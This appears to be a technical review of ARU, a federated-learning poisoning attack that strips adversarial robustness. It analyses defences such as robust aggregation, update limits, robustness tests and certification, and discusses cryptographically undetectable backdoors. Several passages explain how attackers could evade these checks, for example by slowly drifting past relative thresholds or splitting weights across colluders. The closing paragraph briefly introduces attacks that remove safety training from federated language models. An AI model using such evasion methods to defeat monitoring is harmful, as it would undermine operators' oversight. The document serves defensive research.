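Tao and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker can alter the whole training set. They argue that this is realistic when, for example, an organisation releases data for others to inspect but doesn't want competitors to train robust models on it. In ARU, the five malicious clients out of forty can't do this. A larger training budget would not stop ARU, because its attackers send a replacement model regardless of how the honest clients train.

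### Whether ARU was the first attack of its kind

In the 2025 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues claim that, to their knowledge, they are the first to analyse how training-time and test-time attackers can coordinate through ARU. They also claim more broadly that "no existing attack has shown an ability to undermine adversarial training" and its protection against evasion attacks.

The broader claim is wrong because Zizzo and colleagues had published their distillation attack, which undermined adversarial training in the same federated setting, almost three years before the first ARU paper. Another attack in their paper, meant to prevent convergence, halved a hardened MNIST model's robust accuracy under trimmed mean. Kim and colleagues cite this 2020 paper and its 2021 successor, but only as examples of adversarial training as a defence. Outside federated learning, Tao and colleagues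 also designed their stability attack to defeat adversarial training.

The claim about coordination is easier to defend because it concerns one method, but earlier work had already combined poisoning with test-time attacks. Pang and colleagues had studied the combination in general, and the 2021 federated attack planted a weakness for use at test time. Mehra and colleagues had already used poisoning to reduce robustness, and called their work the first clean-label attack to significantly reduce certified robustness.

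ARU uses model replacement to swap a hardened federated model for one that is vulnerable to ordinary PGD but still accurate on clean images. None of these earlier attacks did this, though ARU is not the first to undermine adversarial training. ARU-Extract, which makes the replacement from the hardened model itself, also seems to be new.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Testers can expose a distilled model's false robustness by rescaling its logits. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some cases no set of attacks, however varied, would expose false robustness.

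They consider a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can quickly find, for any input $x$, a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier $h$.

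Suppose an ideal honest training method produces a classifier $h$ with no adversarial examples. Every input to the backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of this result, whose strength depends on what the tester may examine.

#### Hiding a backdoor from queries

The first form works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key.

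The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank outsources a loan classifier, and the company sells customers tiny changes that guarantee approval of their applications, such as changes to the last digits of the requested amount.

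A tester who can only submit inputs has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. Neither PGD nor any other efficient attack would help, because finding an input on which the classifiers differ would amount to forging a signature. Seeing other people's altered applications would not help either.

But a tester who has the model's weights might recognise the checker, even without being able to use it. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checker in this construction. This exposure matters in federated learning because every client receives the weights.

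#### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

The second form hides the backdoor even from a tester with all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier feature classifiers, which have one hidden layer. Training draws that layer's weights at random and leaves them fixed, then learns only how to combine the outputs:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\right)\right)$$

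The company trains the weights $w_i$ honestly but draws the supposedly random vectors $g_i$ from a distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every term and therefore the answer.

To recognise the special distribution, a tester would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. That construction assumes that a problem called sparse PCA is hard.

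The result holds even if the company trains the weights $w_i$ with a method designed to resist adversarial examples. The company's secret key is less secure than a signature key because the company adds the same one to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to recover the key, then attack any other input.

If the cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient procedure can both certify the honest classifier and avoid ever issuing a false certificate. Such a procedure could not certify the backdoored classifier for changes as large as the key, and this difference would reveal the backdoor.

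Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input. This can remove the effect of a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change to the input that triggers the backdoor. However, more noise lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses a larger change.

#### What the theorem leaves open for trained networks

The theorem concerns hidden backdoors that someone plants deliberately, and it does not show that ordinary adversarially trained networks contain them. The strongest result covers only networks whose random first layer stays fixed during training, whereas the ARU experiments train all layers of MobileNetV2 and the other networks. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial weights could survive such training.

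They prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that its outputs stay the same but the gradient of any loss with respect to its weights is zero. Gradient descent then cannot change the network. Signature backdoors can therefore survive further training, but the rewritten network has an extra layer, so a tester who has the weights may notice something unusual.

A malicious client would struggle to use either construction. It normally can't add a signature checker to an architecture the server has fixed, or choose everyone's random starting weights. Averaging with other clients' models would also change its model's weights directly, even if gradient descent could not. A malicious server, or an outside company that trains the whole model, is much closer to the attacker in the theorem.

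## Changing how the server combines updates

An ARU attack takes effect when the server combines the clients' updates, so combining them differently could stop it. In the CIFAR-10 tests, gradual attacks succeeded against trimmed mean when it trimmed too little, while the median withstood any minority of attackers. Kim and colleagues still hesitate to recommend the median because they think it exposes clients' updates, and propose a compromise between the two rules.

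### A median for five layers

Kim and colleagues' compromise, a hybrid defence, applies the median to layers 1, 2, 4, 14 and 17 of MobileNetV2, where they believe most of the robustness lies, and trimmed mean to the other 16. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against the gradual attacks that had beaten trimmed mean. The table shows robust accuracy after 20 rounds. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the lost robustness that the hybrid saved.

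| Attackers | $tm$ | $\beta$ | Trimmed mean | Hybrid | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.078 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.225 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.121 | 0.237 | 38% |

These shares assume that each model started with a robust accuracy of 0.427, the value for the fully trained model without an attack. They are approximate because the models in this test had trained for 150 rounds instead of 200.

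The hybrid reduced the loss of robustness in all four settings, but by less than half in each. Under the two stronger attacks, the model still misclassified more than 90% of adversarial images. Clean accuracy stayed between 0.78 and 0.83, so an operator would have had no warning without testing on adversarial images.

The result also suggests that the five protected layers don't hold most of the network's robustness. If they did, protecting them should have preserved much more of it. In the first and third settings, trimmed mean hardly slowed the attack, so after 20 rounds the 16 unprotected layers had probably moved most of the way to the non-robust model $R$. This left roughly a FedAvg network with five hardened layers, whose robust accuracy was about 0.08. The layer swap had suggested that the five layers matter, but its evidence was weaker because the swap also damaged clean accuracy,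 which survived here.

The attackers in this test behaved as they had against plain trimmed mean. Kim and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows which layers the server protects, although anyone could learn this from their paper. Such an attacker could freeze the five protected layers while extracting $R$ and retrain only the others, so that $R$ works with the hardened versions of those five and the median has nothing to block. Even the unprepared attackers reduced robust accuracy to 0.08, so a prepared one would probably do at least as well.

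Another missing comparison is a run with the median on five other layers. It would show whether a stricter rule on any quarter of the network would help as much as one on the chosen layers.

### Whether trimmed mean is more private than the median

With forty clients, the median is the average of the middle two values. Trimmed mean gives the same result if the server discards 19 values at each end, so the hybrid is trimmed mean with a very large trim on five layers and a small one on the rest. It is therefore hard to see how one part could preserve privacy and the other violate it.

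Trimmed mean is not linear in the clients' updates, although Kim and colleagues group it with FedAvg as a rule that is linear and therefore private. Suppose three clients each send one value, and the server discards the highest and lowest. The trimmed mean is 0 if the clients send 0, 0 and 3, and also if they send 0, 3 and 0. Adding the two sets client by client gives 0, 3 and 3. A linear rule would have to return 0 for these sums, but their trimmed mean is 3.

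Linearity matters because ordinary secure aggregation gives the server only a total, and the server cannot tell from a total which value to discard. To apply either rule, it must sort the individual values, so it has to see them or use more elaborate cryptography. The hybrid therefore exposes every layer to inspection, not just five.

Trimmed mean reveals less than the median to someone who sees only the new global model. With $tm=0.05$, that person learns the average of 36 clients' values for each weight, whereas with the median they learn the average of just two. If the number of clients is odd, the median is one client's exact value, though the model does not show whose. Kim and colleagues raise a separate objection, that the server examines individual updates.

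They also say that a server can have only two of robustness, privacy and low overhead, citing the journal version of a paper on robust aggregation. The earlier version, *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019), makes a narrower point: secure computation is most efficient for linear functions such as an average, so it was unclear whether anyone could compute a nonlinear rule under it with reasonable overhead.

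Their solution builds a robust rule out of ordinary secure averages. It approximates the geometric median, the point $z$ that minimises the total distance to the clients' models $w_k$, weighted by their shares of the data $\alpha_k$:

$$\min_z \sum_{k}\alpha_k\lVert z-w_k\rVert$$

The server sends out a guess for $z$. Each client measures how far its model is from the guess and divides its usual weight by that distance, so distant models count for less. A secure average with the new weights gives the next guess without revealing any individual model. About three repetitions are enough, which triples the communication.

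Each client calculates its own weight. An attacker who sends $-31$ when everyone else sends 1.0 should give itself a tiny weight, but under secure aggregation nobody can check that it does. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that no rule built from secure averages can withstand clients who cheat during the averaging. Their method covers attackers who submit a bad model and then follow the protocol. ARU attackers have no reason to follow it unless trusted hardware forces them to.

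### Sorting values the server cannot read

Newer systems use heavier cryptography to remove the need for honest clients. In *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), two or more servers share the work, and clients' updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest. All clients encrypt their updates and multiply them by the same secret random number. To compute a trimmed mean, the servers subtract pairs of these encrypted values and decrypt only the differences. The sign of each difference shows which of the two clients sent the larger value, so the servers can sort the values, discard the extremes and average the rest.

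The amount of communication depends strongly on the rule. With two servers, 50 clients and a model of 100,000 weights, Kasyap and colleagues report 0.824 GB for trimmed mean and 0.005 GB for a simple check on the size of each update. With 200 clients, trimmed mean needs 5.9 GB, while the size check still needs 0.005 GB. MobileNetV2 has more than twenty times as many weights, so if communication grew in proportion, trimmed mean with 50 clients would need over 16 GB per round. Hospitals could handle that much data with difficulty, but it would be impractical for phones.

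Trimming more values takes no extra work in this protocol, because the servers have to sort the values anyway. The median would therefore take about as much work as trimmed mean and be about as private.

*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) even makes the median the easier rule to compute without revealing participants' values. Its participants have no central server and find the median by counting. For a given weight, each participant answers whether its value is at most some number $p$, and a secure protocol adds up the answers. If more than half say yes, the median is at most $p$, and the next question uses a lower number. Each question halves the range, so finding a median between $-1$ and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 questions.

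This suits secure computation because each step requires only a sum. It also limits the effect of lying, since a participant can answer only 0 or 1 and a false answer changes the count by one. Touat and colleagues' system tolerates just under a quarter of participants being malicious, such as nine out of forty. They simulated up to a million participants and reduced the heaviest communication load on any one participant by almost three orders of magnitude from that of the closest earlier system.

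Some leakage may be unavoidable. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (Yu, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks without a server, where an eavesdropper reads every message. Computing an exact median there inevitably reveals whether each participant's value is above or below it. For trimmed mean, the paper's method reveals the discarded extreme values. Encrypted channels would hide more, but this analysis does not support the idea that trimmed mean is more private than the median.

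Other recent protocols make different trade-offs between communication and trust. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), each client's communication grows with the square of the number of clients when the server uses Krum. The protocol in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) reduces this to linear growth but needs a trusted third party to set up the system.

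A less demanding option is to average clients in small random groups under secure aggregation and apply the median to the group averages, so that the server cannot read any single update. Touat and colleagues describe an older system, SHARE, that works this way. However, one attacker can corrupt its whole group's average. If the server divides forty clients into eight groups of five and five clients are malicious, about four of the eight groups will contain an attacker on average. The median can fail when half of its inputs are bad, so this grouping would lose most of the median's protection. With groups of two, at most five of the twenty groups would be bad, but each client's update would be hidden only by being averaged with one other.

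None of these papers tests unhardening, but they show that a server could compute the median without seeing any individual update, with overhead that some federations could accept. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to choose the hybrid, which currently preserves much less robustness than the median does.

### Limits on update size

A limit on the size of each update is much cheaper to enforce privately, because the server can check each client separately and never has to compare two of them. If client $i$ exceeds a limit $C$, the server shrinks its change to length $C$ before averaging:

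$$U_i' = G^t+\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert U_i-G^t\rVert}\right)\left(U_i-G^t\right)$$

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server cannot enforce the limit itself and clients have to prove that their updates respect it. Kasyap and colleagues compared RoFL, a single-server system of this kind, with their own system, which uses several servers. RoFL took 4,742 seconds and 11.4 GB to aggregate a model with 818,000 weights, while their system took about one second and 0.016 GB. Their choice of settings may have favored their own system, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large by itself.

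The limit should stop one-shot ARU by a single client. To move the global model $G^t$ all the way to the non-robust model $R$, a lone attacker among forty equal clients has to send an update of length $40D$, where $D = \lVert R-G^t\rVert$ is the distance between the two models. If the limit is $D$, the attacker moves the global model only a fortieth of the way to $R$.

Gradual attacks by several clients are a different matter. When $N$ of $n$ clients attack, each sends an update of length

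$$\beta\,\frac{n}{N}\,D$$

With ten attackers out of forty and $\beta=0.2$, this is $0.8D$, which is less than the plain difference between the two models. A limit of $D$ would not affect these attackers at all. A tighter limit would slow them down, since together they can move the global model by at most $NC/n$ per round. If nothing pulled the model back, they would need

$$\frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{D}{C}$$

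rounds to reach $R$. For ten attackers and a limit of a tenth of $D$, that is 40 rounds. For one attacker it is 400.

An operator can't make $C$ arbitrarily small, because the limit also applies to honest clients. A sensible choice would be close to the usual length $h$ of an honest update. Whether the defence works then depends mainly on the ratio $D/h$. Ten attackers need about four rounds if the ratio is 1 and about 200 if it is 50, which gives the honest clients much longer to restore robustness.

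Kim and colleagues did not test a size limit or report this ratio, which would be easy to measure in their set-up. Measurements should cover both a ready-made $R$ and an extracted one, because the two may differ a lot. An extracted model is only ten rounds of retraining away from the global model. If the colluders' joint updates were about as long as ordinary honest ones, $D$ could be at most about $10h$, and ten attackers would need at most 40 rounds. But their updates could well be longer, because the colluders train on data that the model initially gets wrong.

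The ratio would also change during an attack. Honest updates probably grow once the model starts losing robustness, so a limit chosen beforehand might restrict the honest updates that would restore robustness as well as the malicious ones.

In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022), Wang, Hayase and colleagues tested defences against trigger backdoors by training a classifier of handwritten characters for 12,000 rounds with 3% malicious clients. They tried size limits, added noise, the geometric median, a version of Krum, FLAME and several others. Under every defence, the backdoor eventually worked almost every time. They attribute this to backdoor leakage, in which a defence removes most of the malicious contribution in each round but never all of it, and the remainder accumulates.

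Unhardening may accumulate less, because honest clients' adversarial training directly counteracts it. If little enough leaks through, the model might therefore settle at a modest loss of robustness. Nobody has tested this either. The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose would not apply to unhardening, because it trains a second model to double-check predictions of the attacker's target label, and unhardening has no target label.

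### What other defences look for

Kim and colleagues mention several other defences but report no results for them against ARU. Readers have to infer how well each would work from the property of the updates it uses.

**Similarity among the attackers.** FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other too closely over time. It should clearly expose unhardening by several attackers, who all send exactly the same update if they hold equal amounts of data and follow the published formula. It would miss a lone attacker, because no other client would be sending a similar update.

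A group could also escape by having each attacker change a different tenth of the weights. Each would then have to boost its share ten times as much. If the difference between $R$ and the global model is spread evenly over the weights, the size of an attacker's update grows from $0.8D$ to about $2.5D$, which a size limit is more likely to catch. Only one attacker would send an unusual value for any given weight, so even the smallest trim would probably remove it. FoolsGold combined with trimmed mean might therefore be stronger than either alone.

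**Distance from the other clients.** FLAME groups clients by the cosine similarity of their submissions, excludes outliers, limits the size of the remaining updates and adds noise. Ten clients heading for $R$ while thirty move in other directions should form a visible group. For trigger backdoors, FLAME rejected most updates that poisoned the whole network but accepted nearly all that poisoned only critical layers. The attackers could also blend in by adding an honest update to the malicious one. Uneven data would help them, because honest clients' updates would then also point in many directions.

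**Disagreement about each weight.** The robust learning rate defence counts, for every weight, how many clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the difference between the two counts is below a threshold, the server moves the weight in the opposite direction to the average update. Suppose ten attackers send updates that lower a weight and thirty honest clients are evenly split. The difference is ten, so a threshold above ten would reverse the attack. But honest updates that would restore robustness may also lack a large enough majority, especially if only some honest clients train adversarially, and the server would then reverse those updates too.

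**Agreement with trusted data.** In FLTrust, the server trains on a small dataset of its own and compares each client's update $u_i$ with the result, $u_0$. The client's weight in the average is

$$\max\left(0,\cos(u_i,u_0)\right)$$

and the server rescales all updates to the length of $u_0$, so boosting achieves nothing. Everything depends on how the server trains. If it uses adversarial training, $u_0$ should point towards robustness and updates towards $R$ should get little or no weight. If it trains only on clean images, the rule might favour the attackers. On CIFAR-10, the FedAvg model has higher clean accuracy than the hardened one, so a step towards it could look like an improvement. An operator who adds FLTrust to a hardened system without changing the reference training could make unhardening easier.

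Some defences don't try to recognise an attack. MixTailor picks an aggregation rule at random in each round, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to it. This would mostly delay a gradual attack. In the single-weight example with five attackers and $\beta=0.2$, trimming four values at each end lets the weight move 5% of the remaining distance per round, while the median stops it. If the server used each rule in ten of twenty rounds, the attackers would cover about 40% of the distance, compared with 64% under trimmed mean alone.

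Differential privacy belongs here too. It bounds how much any one client can affect the trained model, usually by limiting the size of updates and adding random noise to their sum. A parameter $\varepsilon$ measures the protection, and lower values are stricter. The bound applies to anything one can measure about the model, including its robust accuracy. If $k$ clients are malicious, expected robust accuracy is at least about

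$$e^{-k\varepsilon}\times\text{(expected robust accuracy without them)}$$

apart from a small correction. With five attackers and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a model that would have had a robust accuracy of 0.427 keeps at least 0.26. With $\varepsilon=1$, the guarantee is only 0.003. The calculation follows from the definition of differential privacy, and actual attacks might do much less damage than it allows. But a federation of forty clients would need so much noise to reach $\varepsilon=0.1$ that its model would probably not be robust, or even accurate, to begin with.

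*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2023) gives two guarantees against poisoning. Stricter privacy always tightened the bound on what an attacker could achieve, but the guarantee that individual predictions would stay the same was strongest at a moderate level of privacy, because too much noise made the model worse. More uneven data also reduced the number of attackers this second guarantee could tolerate.

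Robust averaging works less well when clients add noise themselves, because the noise spreads out the honest values and makes malicious ones harder to distinguish. Touat and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters with 24% malicious participants and a weak privacy level of $\varepsilon=100$. Under an attack designed to defeat the median and trimmed mean, clean accuracy was 63.1% when their protocol added noise after hiding the individual values, and 10% when participants added it before the median was computed. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) likewise reports that the benefit of trimmed mean shrinks as noise increases. In that system the server still sees each client's update, and the paper leaves hiding them to future work.

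### The cost on uneven data

Robust averaging can reduce a model's robustness even when nobody attacks. In the test where only 15 of 40 honest clients could make adversarial examples, robustness fell by 14% with trimmed mean and 20% with the median. Kim and colleagues give no corresponding figure for plain averaging, so some of this loss may come from the uneven training rather than the rules. The larger loss with the median suggests that the choice of rule matters. The hybrid has not been tested this way, but its loss would probably fall between the two because it uses the median on some layers.

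Uneven data also make the rules weaker under attack. Touat and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with the attack designed against these rules. When the data were almost evenly spread, clean accuracy was 48% with trimmed mean and 57% with their version of the median. When the data were more uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, it fell to 20% and 17%. A more complex rule called CAF reached 44% on the uneven data, but it requires too much computation to run privately at scale.

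Averaging clients' updates in small groups before taking the median would reduce the loss of robustness. A random group of five would include, on average, nearly two of the 15 clients that train adversarially, so their updates would influence most group averages instead of looking like outliers. But grouping would also spread the influence of malicious clients. A rule based only on how common a change is cannot distinguish a minority that hardens the model from one that unhardens it. To do that, the server would have to measure how each update affects the model's robustness.

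## Testing and repairing robustness during training

A server that checks only clean accuracy can't detect an ARU attack, which may even raise clean accuracy. To catch the loss of robustness, the server or the clients have to run adversarial attacks on each new global model. Kim and colleagues did not test this kind of defence, so the evidence for it comes from work on other attacks.

### A robustness test in every round

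In the simplest version, the server holds some labelled images. After combining the updates, it runs PGD on these images against the new global model and measures robust accuracy. If robust accuracy has fallen too far, the server discards the new model and keeps the old one. The server doesn't need to see individual clients' updates, so the test works under secure aggregation, unlike most defences that compare updates.

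The test needs little computation. Ten PGD steps on 1,000 images require 10,000 forward and backward passes. If forty clients share CIFAR-10 equally, each has 1,250 training images, so the test takes about as much work as eight epochs of ordinary training on one client's data. AutoAttack would take much longer, so a server might run it only every ten or twenty rounds.

Data are harder to obtain, because organisations usually choose federated learning when they can't pool their data. A hundred images are enough to tell a robust accuracy of 43% from one of 0.4%, but detecting smaller losses requires more. The standard error of a measured robust accuracy of 42.7% is about 5 points with 100 images and about 1.6 points with 1,000. Reusing the same images every round cancels some of this error, but attackers who learn which images the server uses can prepare for them.

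### Asking the clients to test

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) lets clients vote on each new global model, because they have data that the server lacks. The server sends the new model and about twenty previously accepted ones to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client measures the models' errors on its own data, class by class, and calculates how the errors changed from one model to the next. If the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones, the client votes to reject the new model. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server keeps the previous model.

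Andreina and colleagues tested this check against Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor for cars in front of striped walls. On CIFAR-10, with five votes needed for rejection, the clients caught every poisoned update and wrongly rejected 2–3% of honest ones. When the server ran the same check alone, it also caught every poisoned update but wrongly rejected 11–19% of honest ones. The check's threshold is strict, so a single tester often raises a false alarm, and voting filters most of these out.

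This check uses errors on unaltered images, so it might miss unhardening. It could flag a one-shot attack that raises clean accuracy, because a sudden drop in errors is also unusual. A gradual attack would change the errors much less in each round. Andreina and colleagues expect that other checks could catch other kinds of backdoor. For unhardening, each client could run PGD on its own images and vote based on the resulting robust accuracy. A client with 100 images would need about 1,000 passes, which might be feasible even on a device too weak for adversarial training.

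Malicious clients can vote to approve a model they have poisoned, or to reject good models and stall the training. If three of ten voters lie and rejection takes four votes, the liars can't block a good model by themselves, but a single false alarm from an honest client would give them the fourth vote. Four of the seven honest clients are enough to reject a bad model. Andreina and colleagues estimate that their system tolerates about three liars in ten, because up to half of the clients misjudged the hardest poisoned models.

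If clients report scores instead of votes, the server should use the median of the reports. If five of the forty ARU clients falsely report a robust accuracy of 1, they could hide a fall from 0.427 to about 0.35 when the server uses an average, but a fall of only about 0.02 when it uses the median. The estimate for the median assumes that scores are normally distributed, with the standard deviation of 0.11 between clients that Kim and colleagues report.

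Sending twenty earlier models takes about 200 MB per selected client, or 20 MB with compression. A vote on robust accuracy could avoid most of this data transfer if clients took part often enough to have stored their own earlier scores.

### Certifying the new model

A model can pass a PGD test without being robust, for example if it was trained with defensive distillation. Zizzo and colleagues therefore added certification to the server's test. Certification is an attempt to prove that no change to a given image within a chosen limit can alter the model's answer.

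Suppose an image has just two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 0.25, and the model gives it these scores:

$$\text{car}=2x_1+x_2,\qquad \text{bird}=x_1-x_2$$

The scores are 0.75 for "car" and 0 for "bird". If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.1, both stay between 0.15 and 0.35. The car score is then between 0.45 and 1.05, and the bird score is between −0.2 and 0.2. The lowest possible car score is higher than the highest possible bird score, so the answer must remain "car".

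With a limit of 0.2, the car score can be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.35 and the bird score from −0.4 to 0.4. These intervals overlap, so this method can't certify the image. The image is still safe, because both scores depend on the same two pixels and the car score minus the bird score is $x_1+2x_2$, which is always at least 0.15.

Zizzo and colleagues use zonotopes, which track such connections. A zonotope expresses each value as a centre plus error terms, for example $x_1=0.25+0.2\epsilon_1$, where $\epsilon_1$ is between −1 and 1. When both scores contain the same error term, subtracting one score from the other accounts for the shared term. However, the method has to approximate ReLU units, so the bounds become looser as the zonotope passes through the network. Failure to certify an image therefore doesn't prove that an attack on it exists.

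They tested the defence in their simulation with 500 clients, where attackers sometimes held a majority of the five clients drawn for a round and could override the median. The server reserved 1,000 MNIST images or 100 CIFAR-10 images for certification, and another 5,000 for measuring clean and PGD accuracy. It accepted a new model under two conditions:

- Clean, PGD and certified accuracy were each at least 90% of the previous round's values.
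- The average certifiable loss had changed by no more than 10%.

If the model failed either condition, the server skipped the round. The certifiable loss for an image with correct label $y$ is

$$\max\left(0,\ \max_{q\ne y}(z_q-z_y)\right)$$

where $z_q-z_y$ is the most by which the score of a wrong class $q$ could exceed the score of the correct class, according to the bounds. It is zero for a certified image. For other images, it measures how far the model is from certification, so it can distinguish two models even when neither has any certified images.

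| Model | MNIST, certified at 0.1 | MNIST, loss at 0.25 | CIFAR-10, certified at 1/255 | CIFAR-10, loss at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly hardened | 91.4% | 33 | 60% | 5,400 |
| Distilled | 0% | 44,000 | 0% | 370,000,000 |
| With in-budget trigger | 0% | 202 | 41% | 15,000 |

The server would have rejected all four poisoned models. The CIFAR-10 model with the trigger was the hardest to distinguish from an honest one, but its certified accuracy was about two thirds of the honest model's, well below the 90% threshold.

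Certification works here as an alarm, but it doesn't guarantee the robustness the operator wants. At the full training limits of 0.25 and 8/255, even the honest models had no certified images. The networks were small, yet certifying one image could still take a few seconds on complex data. MobileNetV2 has many more layers, so the bounds would probably be looser and the computation slower.

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) certify the training process instead of the finished model. They assume that an attacker can alter only a limited number of training examples. After every training step, they calculate a range for each weight that contains every value the attacker could have caused, and they use these ranges to bound the damage to the final model. This bound would not cover ARU, because ARU attackers can send any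 weights they like without following the training procedure.

### An attacker who knows the test images

Certification gives valid guarantees, but only for the images that the server tests. Zizzo and colleagues therefore designed an attacker who knows which images those are. The attacker starts with a distilled model and trains it further to match an honest model's certification results on those images, while trying to keep it vulnerable on all others.

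On MNIST, the attack worked against a server that checked only certified accuracy for input changes of up to 0.1. The resulting model appeared robust to changes of 0.25, but an attacker who rescaled the logits could still fool it with changes of that size. The model did become more robust to changes of up to 0.1.

Matching the certifiable loss at 0.25 was much harder. The attacker had to start at a limit of 0.1 and raise it in steps of 0.01. The server used 1,000 test images, but with only 500 the attack stalled and had found no solution after 72 hours. The model also became more robust in general as the number of test images increased, so a successful attacker would have undone part of the intended damage. On CIFAR-10, the attack did not produce a working model.

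The trigger was even less useful to this attacker, because training to match the certification results removed it and left a robust model.

These results are encouraging because a real attacker would rarely know the server's test images. But they come from one attack method on small networks, and an attack might succeed with a better method or on a larger network. The theory of undetectable backdoors is also a reason not to assume that enough testing will always find a planted weakness.

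### Slow drift past a relative threshold

A server that compares each model only with the previous one can miss a gradual attack. If robust accuracy falls by 9% of its current value in every round, each new model passes the 90% rule. After twenty rounds, the model has $0.91^{20}$, or about 15%, of its original robust accuracy, so a CIFAR-10 model that started at 0.427 would end at about 0.065. Over the same rounds, the certifiable loss could grow to more than five times its original value without changing by more than 10% in any round.

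The gradual attacks in the ARU paper come close to this pattern. Against trimmed mean, the weaker attacks lowered robust accuracy by an average of 6% per round and would have passed the 90% rule if the decline was fairly even across rounds. The stronger attacks would have failed at least once, since they lowered it by an average of 17% per round. But the attackers receive every global model, so they can measure its robust accuracy and lower $\beta$ whenever they risk failing the test.

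Zizzo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes attackers join at random and cannot coordinate over several rounds. That assumption is fairly reasonable when a server draws five clients from 500, because there would usually be honest rounds between the malicious ones, but in the ARU experiments the same five or ten attackers take part in every round. The voting system of Andreina and colleagues could have a similar weakness, since it compares each change with the most recent ones, and a slow attack would gradually become part of that history.

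The obvious remedy is to compare each new model's robustness score with a fixed reference, such as the best score so far. Attackers could then lower robustness by only a limited amount in total, however many rounds they took. The threshold is hard to set because scores also vary when every client is honest.

In a made-up example, an honest model's measured robust accuracy varies around 0.427 with a standard deviation of 0.02, independently from round to round. Requiring each score to be at least 90% of the previous one would reject about 6% of honest rounds. After 100 rounds, the best score so far would be about 0.477, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually well above average by chance. Requiring at least 90% of that best score would reject more than half of honest rounds.

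Requiring only 80% of the best score would reject about 1% of honest rounds and would still prevent attackers from pushing robust accuracy below about 0.38. The server could also use the average of ten good rounds as the reference, so that one lucky score matters less. Honest training can lose robustness too, as it did on MNIST in an earlier federated experiment, and a fixed reference would reject those rounds. The operator may want this, but a rejection wouldn't mean that anyone had attacked.

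A fixed reference also helps little if the attackers are present from the start of training. The model would never become very robust, so its robustness score would not show a large drop. To detect the attack, an operator would need an independent estimate of how robust the model should be, perhaps from a simulation with public data.

### Returning to an earlier model

Once a model fails a robustness test, the repair that takes the least work is to go back to a model that passed. The server loses one round of training after a one-shot attack, but after a gradual attack it may have to go back twenty rounds or more, losing the honest clients' progress in those rounds. Storing the earlier models takes little space. MobileNetV2 takes up roughly 10 MB, so a server could keep every model from a 200-round run in about 2 GB.

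Rolling back doesn't remove the attackers, so they can start again in the next round. Under secure aggregation, the server doesn't know who they are. An operator who doesn't want the median's side effects all the time could switch to it after an alarm.

Attackers can also exploit the repair to stop training altogether. If forty clients take part in every round and the server uses plain averaging, one attacker can spoil every round, and the server will keep returning to the same model. This is still better than releasing an unhardened model. Random sampling reduces the harm. In the simulation by Zizzo and colleagues, attackers had a majority in only about a quarter of the rounds, so training could continue in the others.

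### Retraining the model at the server

The server can instead make the attacked model robust again by running adversarial training on its own images. Ideally, it would do this after the last federated round, so that the attackers can't undo the repair.

One epoch on 5,000 images, half of them altered with ten PGD steps, takes about 30,000 forward and backward passes, so twenty epochs would probably take minutes on a single GPU. The small amount of data is a more serious problem, because the model might become robust around the server's images without becoming much more robust on new ones. It might also lose clean accuracy, as the extracted models did when a few colluders trained them on little data.

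Nobody has reported trying this on an unhardened model. The closest repair that has been measured was on language models, which can lose their safety training much as a classifier loses its robustness.

### Safety attacks on federated language models

In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly train a language model on pairs of instructions and answers. They usually train only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's fixed weights. A model with safety training should answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones.

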